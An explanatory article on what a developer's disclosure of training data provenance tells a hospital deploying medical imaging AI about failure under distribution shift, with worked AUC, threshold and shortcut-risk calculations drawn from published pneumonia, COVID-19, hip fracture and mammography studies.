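# What training provenance tells a deployer about failure on unfamiliar data

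## Training provenance, distribution shift and the deployer's question

Training provenance is what a developer discloses about the origin of a model's training data: which sites or other sources supplied it, what equipment recorded it, whom it describes, when it dates from, and how it was labelled. This disclosure matters most to a deployer, an organisation that uses a model built by someone else. A typical deployer is a hospital that wants software to help read its mammograms. It has the vendor's data sheet and knows its own patients and machines, and it must decide whether the model will work on them.

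A deployer may have very little information about a product's training data. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial product, iCAD's ProFound AI, on images from a screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. According to a company executive, the product was trained on about 6 million images from more than 100 sites in the United States and Europe, mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. That was all the researchers knew about the training data, and iCAD had published nothing more detailed. St. Gallen used Philips machines as well as Siemens and GE ones, and the product's licence covered all three.

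The hospital is worried about distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Researchers call data that differ systematically from the training data out-of-distribution (OOD), though each study defines the boundary differently. An internal test uses new data from the training sites, and an external test uses data from sites that contributed no training data. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) also counts data from a later time period or a different clinical setting as external, which is sensible because a hospital's data can change over time.

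A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Internal tests cannot expose one, because the test data contains it too. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the layout changed. In medical images, a shortcut can be a mark that identifies the hospital, such as the metal token on the X-rays in a pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues.

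### Four kinds of shift

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) classify the ways medical images can differ between training and use. They write X for the image, Y for the label and Z for the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly.

Acquisition shift is a change in P(X|Z), meaning that the same body yields a different image. An example is a brain-tumour model that is trained on images from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner and then used on images from ordinary 1.5-tesla hospital scanners.

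Population shift is a change in P(Z), the distribution of patients' anatomy. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* describes a trial on children of a commercial chest X-ray tool built for adults. The tool did well overall, but better at ages 7 to 14 than at ages 2 to 6. The researchers suspect this is because the shadow of the thymus, a gland in the chest, can look like an enlarged heart in a small child. Castro and colleagues point out that population shift need not, in principle, hurt performance. Where the label derives from the image, a predictor remains valid in a new population if the training data cover the variety found there. They do not claim this for patients of a kind the training data lack.

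Prevalence is the share of cases in a group that have the condition, and prevalence shift is a change in P(Y). Prevalence shift is almost unavoidable in screening, because developers want many cancers to train on and screening finds few. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a mammography model on an enriched British collection and tested it on screening populations in which only about 2% of the images were positive.

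Labelling shift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that two people would label the same image differently. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) studied brain scans of 53 people with multiple sclerosis from four centres, on which seven annotators had outlined the lesions. They trained models on one annotator's outlines, tested them against another's, and estimated how much each kind of shift contributed to the change in overlap between the model's outline and the human one. Annotation accounted for 7.4% on average and image acquisition for 1.6%. When they instead moved a model to an unseen centre, acquisition accounted for 6.5% and annotation for 2.6%. The spread around these averages was larger than the averages, so the ordering is more reliable than the exact figures.

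Castro and colleagues list a fifth kind, manifestation shift, in which the disease itself appears differently in the body. A deployer would have to look for it under population, since the description of patients is the only part of a data sheet likely to contain signs of it.

The remedy depends on the type of shift. If a hospital knows its own disease frequency, it can correct for prevalence shift by reweighting. For labelling shift, Castro and colleagues see no clear solution short of recalibrating labels or annotating some of the data again. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) explains that a change in image characteristics can move a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in disease frequency, so the outputs may not be enough to choose a remedy. A hospital whose scores gradually rise may have new machines or more patients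 with the disease. Even when provenance predicts nothing by itself, it lets the hospital check which of the two has changed since training.

### What the usual figures measure

A small invented example can define the measures that vendors and researchers report. In this example, a model gives each of 100 patients a score between 0 and 1, and 20 of them have the disease. A new scanner later raises every score without changing the patients' ranking.

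| Patients | With disease | Without disease | Score, old scanner | Score, new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 4 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 0 | 60 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The hospital flags everyone who scores above 0.5, a threshold called the operating point. On the old scanner, the model flags 20 patients. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it does not flag, is 76 out of 80, or 95%.

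The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random diseased patient scores higher than a random healthy one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The 20 diseased and 80 healthy patients form 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. Each of the 16 high-scoring diseased patients outranks 76 healthy ones and ties with 4, which counts as 76 + 4/2 = 78. Each of the other 4 outranks 60 and ties with 16, which counts as 60 + 16/2 = 68. The total is 16 × 78 + 4 × 68 = 1,520, so the AUC is 1,520 / 1,600 = 0.95.

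Calibration is the match between scores and actual frequencies. It is perfect on the old scanner, where 80% of the patients who score 0.80 have the disease, as do 20% of those who score 0.20.

On the new scanner the AUC is still 0.95, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. But 40 patients now score above the threshold, twice as many as before. The model flags all 20 diseased patients, but it also raises 20 false alarms instead of 4, so specificity drops to 75%. The model is also no longer calibrated, since a score of 0.60 now corresponds to a 20% chance of disease. Van Calster and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its estimates were divided by 100, even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery, yet the AUC would not change.

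This is a threshold failure. The model still ranks the patients in the same order, but the old threshold no longer gives the intended operating point. The hospital can fix this by moving the threshold, here to any value between 0.60 and 0.95. A ranking failure is worse. On another scanner, the scores of 8 of the 16 high-scoring diseased patients might drop to 0.00 while those of 8 healthy patients rise from 0.00 to 0.80. The model would still flag 20 people, so a hospital that monitored only the number of flags would not notice the change. But the model would now find only 8 of the 20 cases, and its AUC would be 0.65. No threshold would fix this, because the hospital would have to flag everyone to catch every case.

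Prevalence shift mostly affects the threshold and the calibration. If the scanner stays the same but the disease becomes half as common, with 20 cases among 200 patients, the top score of 0.80 goes to 16 diseased and 9 healthy people. That score now means a 64% risk, while sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't change. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, found the same pattern in 30 medical image tasks. As they moved the test data away from the class balance used in development, calibration generally worsened and thresholds tuned on the development data were no longer the best, but AUC held steady. Of 53 publications that had used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

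Threshold failure also happens with real systems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of Google's mammography system at two London screening services, which began in late 2023 and had no influence on anyone's care. The team had set the system's threshold on images from 2016. The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, yet the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3% respectively. In the earlier test on stored images from five services, its recall rate had been 6.5%. After about two weeks the team moved the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The second figure is still high, which suggests that resetting a threshold on a couple of weeks of data is less exact than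 the invented counts make it look.

Roschewitz and colleagues, several of whom worked for a company that sells such software, showed how much lost performance can be recovered when a model still ranks cases well. They measured sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. On an unfamiliar make of scanner, their model reached only 0.295. When they matched the distribution of its scores to the distribution on the familiar scanner, without using any diagnoses, the figure rose to 0.651. So a vendor who reports only a high external AUC has shown that the model ranks cases well on unfamiliar data, but not whether its threshold still works there.

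### How much a disclosure can predict

Predictions based on training provenance vary in usefulness. The least useful is only that performance will fall. A more useful prediction specifies the patient group or machine on which it will fall, and the most useful also estimates by how much. Unless a hospital tests the model itself, it needs that estimate to decide whether to use the model.

In St. Gallen, a careful reader of the executive's one-line list of equipment could have correctly picked out Philips as the machine to worry about. Blum and colleagues found that, with one threshold for all machines, the software flagged 23.5% of the Siemens images, 22.7% of the GE images and 5.0% of the Philips images. It caught 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens and on GE, but 65.7% on Philips. The researchers suspect a lack of training on Philips images, but say image processing or positioning could also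 be to blame.

However, a deployer could not have predicted from the list the direction or size of the error, or whether a new threshold would be enough to correct it. Philips images scored too low, whereas in Kelly and colleagues' stored images a newer Hologic model had a higher recall rate than the older one. A separate threshold for Philips images raised sensitivity to 77.1%, still the lowest of the three. That figure is based on only 35 cancers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 90%, so it is unclear whether some ranking failure remains.

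The disclosure "trained on adults" has a longer track record. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that applied such models to children without adapting them. All but two reported a fall in performance, and children aged two or under fared worst. The disclosure therefore does well on the weakest grade and fairly well on the middle grade, even allowing for the high risk of bias that the reviewers found in most of the studies. But a deployer cannot use it to predict the size of the fall. For tools that detect lung nodules, sensitivity ranged from 68% to 100% in adults and from 26% to 68% in children, and a hospital that knows only that its tool was trained on adults cannot tell where the tool lies in the children's range. Even a fuller data sheet would not remove the problem of underspecification,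 which means that models trained on the same data with the same procedure can score alike on internal tests and still differ elsewhere.

### Why medical imaging is the test bed

To find out whether provenance predicts failure, researchers need a record of where the data came from and a measurement of how the model performed on data from elsewhere. Medical imaging has both more often than most fields. Hospitals know which site and machine produced a scan, and many hospitals perform the same task, so researchers can test one model at several sites. Kelly and colleagues' test on stored images covered 115,973 women at five British services and three makes of machine. Researchers in imaging can also check a model against outcomes established independently of it. That study followed the women for 39 months to learn who had cancer, which a hospital cannot know on the day it reads the image.

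Many of the founding studies, including those that defined shortcuts and shifts, predate 2025 and describe older networks than the ones vendors now sell. Their definitions still hold up, but their numbers are less reliable, and deployers need to compare an old estimate of how much performance falls at a new hospital with a recent one before relying on it. The 2026 studies from London and St. Gallen leave little doubt that threshold failure, at least, has persisted beyond the early models.

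## Reading a table of sites and diagnoses for shortcut risk

A data sheet that lists a model's training sites can help a deployer judge the risk of a shortcut, but only if it also gives the number of images and positive cases from each site. When one hospital supplies most of the sick patients and another most of the healthy ones, a model can score well by recognising the hospital. The deployer can calculate that score from the counts without running the model.

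Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia in 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Their 2018 paper, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, includes a table of sites and diagnoses that can be read for shortcut risk.

| Hospital system | X-rays | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | Prevalence |
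|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 14,515 | 27,881 | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1,353 | 110,767 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 39 | 3,768 | 1.0% |

Mount Sinai's pneumonia prevalence is very high for two reasons. Most of its images came from portable machines, which staff bring to inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images from radiologists' reports was also more liberal, counting pneumonia as present when a radiologist only raised it as a possibility.

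### What recognising the hospital is worth

Suppose a model ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image the same score, and every NIH image the same lower score. Call the share of all positives that come from Mount Sinai *a*, and the share of all negatives that come from there *b*. A random positive outranks a random negative when the positive is from Mount Sinai and the negative is from NIH, which has probability a(1 − b). The two tie when they come from the same hospital, which has probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Since a tie counts as half,

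AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = (1 + a − b) / 2.

Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 positives (91.5%) and 27,881 of the 138,648 negatives (20.1%). Predicting the diagnosis from the site alone therefore gives an AUC of (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2 = 0.857. Zech and colleagues did the same check on their test images, about a fifth of the total, and measured 0.861. They added this check only after external review.

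The method works for any number of sites. The deployer sorts them by prevalence, counts the pairs in which the positive comes from the site with higher prevalence, and adds half the pairs in which both come from the same site. Including Indiana changes the result only slightly, from 0.857 to 0.859.

A plain list of sites would not allow this calculation. It would mention Mount Sinai and NIH whichever disease the model was meant to find, but the value of the shortcut depends heavily on the disease. The study's table also has counts for eight other findings, and the same formula gives these results for some of them:

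| Finding | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC from hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 34.2% | 1.2% | 0.857 |
| Enlarged heart | 33.7% | 2.5% | 0.816 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 16.9% | 2.1% | 0.757 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 46.1% | 11.9% | 0.703 |
| Nodule | 1.3% | 5.6% | 0.600 |
| Emphysema | 3.1% | 2.2% | 0.535 |

For emphysema, recognising the hospital predicts the diagnosis only slightly better than chance. The calculation requires the number of images from each hospital as well as the prevalence. If the two hospitals had kept their pneumonia rates but supplied equal numbers of images, the result would be 0.783 instead of 0.857.

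### Whether the model used the hospital

A model using the shortcut could score 0.857 on pooled test images from these two hospitals, but this is not evidence that any model does use it. A network might be unable to tell the hospitals apart, or it might rely on the signs of pneumonia even if it can.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. The network used the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but cropping out the token would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

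But a source can be easy to recognise and still be a poor shortcut. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. The researchers later found that the two departments used machines of different makes, and that the hospital's archive held the emergency images in inverted colours. Pneumonia prevalence was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. With 28,841 ward images and 2,235 emergency ones, the formula gives an AUC of only 0.51, so telling the departments apart would barely help a model predict pneumonia.

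Whether the pneumonia models used the hospital is harder to establish. The AUCs for each combination of training and test data offer some clues:

| Training images | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

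The model trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The models trained on one hospital did about as well on those images, so training on both hardly improved the model's ability to tell sick from healthy patients within a hospital. Its advantage came from pairs in which the sick patient was from one hospital and the healthy patient from the other. These make up about three quarters of all pairs, and to reach 0.931 the model must have scored the sick patient higher in about 98% of them.

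A deployer can ask any vendor for this comparison, because a vendor that can calculate a pooled AUC can usually calculate one for each site. A pooled AUC well above the AUC at every site is a warning sign, though not proof. The model trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned that the two hospitals differ in prevalence, yet it scored 0.862 on the pooled images, higher than at either hospital. The pooled score may have been higher because Mount Sinai's inpatients looked sicker.

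The AUC of the model trained on both hospitals fell to 0.815 at Indiana, which supplied none of its training images. With the threshold set to catch about 95% of cases, specificity was 70.6% on the pooled internal images but 23.0% at Indiana, so the model would have flagged more than three quarters of healthy patients there for follow-up.

Still, 0.815 was the best result of the three models at Indiana. Indiana had only 39 positive cases, so the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.745 to 0.885) and the order of the three models is uncertain. Pooling inflated the internal figure, but there is no sign that it made this model worse elsewhere. Compton and colleagues have, however, found cases in which adding a second hospital does harm. A deployer with the table would have had good reason to distrust the 0.931, but no reason to prefer a model trained on one hospital.

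### Varying only the prevalence gap

Hospitals differ in many ways besides prevalence, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial groups, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and men and women had it equally often. They varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. In the table below, the AUC from hospital alone comes from the formula, and the other two AUCs are the study's measurements.

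| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal prevalence, the model did about as well on Indiana images as on internal ones. As the difference in prevalence grew in either direction, the internal AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell. This is the study's best evidence that the models used the source hospital to predict the diagnosis, because the design held the overall prevalence, the sex balance and the number of patients from each hospital constant.

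The two training sites here differ in prevalence, so the site is a clue to the diagnosis. This is different from a prevalence shift between training and use, which leaves the AUC unchanged.

The calculation can show which internal results to distrust, but not how far the AUC will fall at a new hospital. In both of the most unequal groups, recognising the hospital was enough for an AUC of 0.758, but the drop from the internal test to Indiana was 0.258 when most of the cases came from Mount Sinai and 0.166 when most came from NIH. The internal AUC was significantly higher than the Indiana one in all four unequal groups. It is less certain that the models got worse at Indiana as the gap between the hospitals widened, because the confidence intervals there were nearly 0.2 wide.

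### Shortcuts inside one hospital system

A table of sites cannot reveal a shortcut that exists within a single site. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of them with a fracture (*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, 2019). They trained models to predict 20 things from the image: whether there was a fracture, five facts about the patient, and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, technician and date.

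All 20 models did better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for the scanner's make and 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority, but only 0.78 for the fracture.

Facts about how a hospital handles a case can help predict fracture because staff treat patients differently depending on how likely a fracture seems. A model given only these facts, without the image, predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the result.

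To find out whether the image model depended on these other variables, the researchers built test sets in which the variables no longer predicted fracture. They kept the 207 test images with fractures and paired each with a fracture-free image from a similar case. When they picked the fracture-free images at random, the AUC was 0.77, almost the same as on the full test set. The results for closer matches were as follows:

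| Matched on | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent fall | 0.67 |
| All of these plus the hospital's handling of the case | 0.52 |

An AUC of 0.52, with a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, is no better than chance. Matching on age and sex, which vendors are most likely to report, would not have revealed the problem.

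But this was a weak model. Badgeley and colleagues took a network trained on everyday photographs, changed only its final step, and summarised each X-ray in ten numbers. They also shrank the images to 299 by 299 pixels, and only 572 of the training images had fractures. A model like this may be unable to detect most fractures directly, which would leave it only the confounding variables to predict from.

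In a counterexample from the same paper, Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching with a hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, Australia, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. The Adelaide team had twice as many training images and a fracture rate of 12%, took all its patients from emergency departments, and checked its labels more carefully. Its system first located the hip joint, then examined that area at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

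The Adelaide data included fewer variables to match on, so the test was less demanding. Because the two projects differed in both data and method, the comparison cannot show which difference mattered, but it does show that a model can learn the disease itself from ordinary hospital data. A deployer with only a table of cases by scanner could not tell which kind of model the vendor had built.

A shortcut can cause trouble even in a hospital where it keeps working. A doctor who reads a fracture score usually also knows the patient's age and whether they fell. If the score already reflects those facts, the doctor may count them twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient facts as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model that used both together. A test of the image model alone would not reveal this small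 loss.

### When all the positives come from one source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained detectors on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another. With all the positives and none of the negatives in one source, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the formula gives an AUC of 1.0. A model could get a perfect score without learning anything about the disease.

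In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined what models learn from such data by training models on each of two datasets and testing them on both. They built the first dataset in the usual way, with 408 X-rays from an online COVID-19 collection, many of them figures from scientific papers, and 112,120 older NIH X-rays as negatives. The second had 1,596 COVID-19 X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, and 96,270 negatives from one hospital in the same region.

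In the preprint by DeGrave and colleagues, the AUCs were 0.992 and 0.995 on internal data and 0.76 and 0.70 on external data. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, the models lost about half or more of their performance above chance. The researchers had expected the Valencia data to be safer because it all came from one region. A deployer with only a list of sites might well have thought the same, but counting positives by source would have shown that the two classes were just as separate as in the other dataset.

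These researchers had more direct evidence that the models used shortcuts. X-rays carry markers that indicate the patient's left or right side, and marker style differed between sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the model's outputs far more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the predicted chance of COVID-19. The team considered other explanations for the drop in performance on external data, but the drop persisted with simpler networks, and also when they counted only patients in whose X-rays a radiologist saw signs of the disease.

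DeGrave and colleagues also warn that an external test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new site. For example, their networks could determine a patient's sex from external X-rays almost perfectly. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 at both the old and the new hospitals, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still do well on the external test. The team concludes that only a minority of its models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, though it inferred this and did not measure it directly.

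A more detailed table can help predict whether a shortcut will carry over. One possible shortcut is the direction of the X-ray beam through the chest, since staff often use the front-to-back view for patients who are too ill to stand. In the Valencia data, 58.1% of the images in the COVID-19 collection had this view, against 4.7% of the negatives. In the other dataset, the figures were 26% and 40%. The other dataset would therefore mislead a model that had learned from the Valencia data to associate the front-to-back view with COVID-19, and an external test would reveal the shortcut. If the view had been more common among COVID-19 images in both datasets, the test might not have revealed it.

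The simplest remedy is for every institution in a study to supply both positive and negative cases, as DeGrave and Janizek recommend in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Correcting the problem after the data has been collected is much harder. Janizek explains in a 2021 article from the Allen School, their university department, that the usual techniques for removing a source's influence don't work when source and disease coincide perfectly. DeGrave says in the same article that clinical use of these COVID-19 models was probably rare or nonexistent, since doctors normally diagnosed the disease with a laboratory test.

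Other teams' COVID-19 models show that a deployer who compares only internal scores can choose the model that does worse on external data. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) describes three published models that scored above 0.93 on test images from the public collection used to develop them. All three did clearly worse on external images and could not tell the patient groups apart on realistic hospital data. The model in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) had a lower internal AUC of 0.82, but scored between 0.79 and 0.82 on three external datasets with a quite different mix of scanner makes.

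### Recognition of the source in newer studies

The networks in these founding studies are old, but newer ones can still recognise where an image came from. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) trained networks to identify which of four large public collections, three American and one Spanish, a chest X-ray came from, using 100,000 images from each. They cropped the images to the lungs and blacked out the top corners, where most markers are. Their best network was still right 99.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right 99.0% of the time when they removed everything except the lungs, the heart and nearby vessels, and 88.6% of the time on line drawings of the organs' outlines.

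Outlines contain no scanner noise or contrast, so at least part of the signal must come from something else, such as the patients' bodies or how staff position them. Dack and Dai suggest that hidden demographic differences could contribute. Image quality can also act as a shortcut by itself. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, show that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can make COVID-19 models perform worse on new data. A vendor's statement that it removed text and markers from its training images is therefore little reassurance.

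The newest of Dack and Dai's three network designs, a 2021 vision transformer, did somewhat worse than the older two, with 91.6% on the heart and lungs. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that another network recognized the same four collections almost perfectly.

Many developers now adapt a foundation model, a network already trained on a large image collection, to their specific task. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public models by which chest X-rays each one treats as similar. How much two models agreed depended more on the source collection and the X-ray view than on the medical findings. This suggests that the source still strongly influences how such models represent images, but it does not show that a diagnostic tool built on one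 would use the source as a shortcut.

A recent mammography study, *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing that. It began with 5,997 cases from a Canadian screening programme, of which only 149 were suspicious. To give their model more positives, the researchers added cases from two other collections that had no normal screening exams, so all the negatives still came from Canada. If every case in the two extra collections counts as a positive, the formula gives an AUC of about 0.98 for separating positives from negatives by source alone. Using an unmodified foundation model for mammograms, the researchers could identify the collection with an AUC of 0.9998.

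Adding the extra cases lowered performance on Canadian test images, as a deployer might have feared from the table. The AUC fell from 0.737 to about 0.64 with either extra collection and to 0.620 with both. The researchers attribute the drop at least partly to the models recognizing the source of an image, but another of their results is hard to reconcile with that explanation. When they tested the models on sets that included positives from the extra collections, the AUCs were only about 0.65, although a model that relied on the source should have scored far higher.

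So the counts correctly showed that the mix of data was risky, but the shortcut may not be why performance fell. The added cases also differed medically from the Canadian ones. Many had obvious tumours, whereas screening mostly finds subtle changes. In addition, one collection was scanned film. Separating these explanations would require testing the models directly, for example with the image-shuffling test of Ong Ly and colleagues.

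## Whether more training sites, or more similar ones, predict better transfer

If a data sheet doesn't give the number of cases from each site, the deployer has only a list of hospitals, or just their number. A long list suggests that the training data were varied enough for the model to work at another hospital, and the model also seems more likely to work at the deployer's hospital if the list includes a similar one. The evidence is better for similarity than for the number of hospitals, but there are many exceptions to both.

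### The number of sites across published models

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies from 2015 to 2021 that tested systems for reading medical images on external data. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) did worse on external data than on internal data. The drop was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms (49%) and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). The reviewers looked for study features associated with a larger drop and found none. In a passage quoted in Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, they add that neither the size of the development dataset nor the number of institutions that supplied it had a statistically significant effect.

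Given this null result, the number of institutions is probably not a strong predictor across the field as a whole, but the review could easily have missed a modest effect. Ridley reports in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* that about half of the algorithms were for the chest and the rest for the brain, bones, abdomen, breast and other parts. Dataset size and prevalence also varied widely, and the external datasets were much smaller than the development ones, which makes each measured drop noisy. This variation and noise could hide a benefit from extra sites. Even without them, a standard test on 86 data points has only about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3.

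The size of the drop is also a flawed measure of robustness, because a shortcut in pooled data raises the internal score. Of the three pneumonia models that Zech and colleagues tested at Indiana, the one trained on two hospitals had the largest drop but also the highest AUC there. External scores can also be misleading. The largest improvement on external data was measured on a public breast ultrasound collection that contained many very easy examples. *Exploring Model Generalizability* (Gao) reports external testing in only 83 of the 6,018 papers reviewed, so the 86 algorithms may not be typical.

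A longer list of training sites gives a deployer choosing between unrelated products no reason to expect a smaller drop in performance. A developer can't learn from the review whether adding sites would improve a particular model, and would need to run an experiment to find out.

### Experiments that change the number of sites

The cleanest experiments hold the amount of data constant. *Deep Learning-Based Diffusion MRI Tractography* (2025) compares a model trained on 20 people from six sites with one trained on 20 people from a single site. Tractography reconstructs the brain's nerve pathways from MRI scans, and the models are scored from 0 to 100 on how much their output overlaps with a reference reconstruction. On people from the five sites missing from the single-site model's training data, the six-site model scored 64.9 and the single-site model 63.1. On people from the one site included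 in both models' training data, the six-site model led by nearly as much, 63.7 to 62.0. Its small advantage therefore seems to have little to do with unfamiliar sites.

*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) reports a less favourable result for pooling. The researchers trained five networks on one or two of three datasets and tested them on a dataset left out of training. Training on two datasets gave an average AUC of 0.695. Cutting the combined data to the size of the smaller single dataset gave 0.712, so the extra images did not help. Training on only the better of the two datasets beat the full combination by 0.048 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.092). This is a demanding comparison, because a developer would not have known in advance which dataset was better. On one of the three datasets, though, the choice made no difference, because models trained on one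 source and on two both performed at chance.

A third experiment, in *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026), used microscope images of brain tissue, with individual brains as the sources. Spreading a fixed number of image patches over more brains, from one up to 18, did not detectably improve performance on new brains. The models did substantially better on brains included in their training data, so differences between brains clearly mattered. The experiment is only a loose analogy for hospitals, which differ from one another in other ways than brains do.

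Adding a training site usually also adds data, and the results then look better. In *Generalizable machine learning models for rapid antimicrobial resistance prediction*, Duroux, Meyer and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which antibiotics a microbe resists, using laboratory spectra from four Swiss institutions. They scored the models by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a model finds resistant samples with few false alarms. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing would have scored between 15 and 25.

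When tested at an institution outside their training data, models trained on three institutions scored about 11 points higher on average than models trained on one. Three institutions also supply more samples than one, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the gain came from variety. Even with three institutions and the best data encoding, scores were 24 points below those of models trained and tested at the same institution. When the test institution was in the training data, training on it alone was sometimes better than training on three.

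The best evidence for training on more sites comes from *Exploring the limits of localization*, which compares ways of predicting acute kidney injury at 23 hospitals. A model built only on a hospital's own data was not the best choice for any of them. Five hospitals had too few cases to train their own model, and single-hospital models that beat a simple combination of models generally did so at the largest hospitals. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) describes the same pattern across three sites, where the advantage of multi-site over local training narrowed as the local data grew.

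Much of the benefit of extra sites may therefore come from the extra data. In both studies, the hospitals had also contributed data to the multi-site models, which a hospital that buys a product usually has not done.

### Same country or city, and elsewhere

A deployer without a detailed description of the training hospitals can at least check whether they are nearby. Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, reviewed 171 studies of systems that regulators had approved or hospitals already used, covering 209,772 patients. They call a test out-of-distribution if it crossed a border or moved to another city, and compare the accuracy of models and clinicians on the same cases:

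| Where the test patients came from | Models | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| The country or city where the model was developed | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% |

Clinicians' accuracy was only 1.0 points lower on the cases from elsewhere, while the models' was 8.8 points lower. This suggests that the models did worse not just because those cases were harder.

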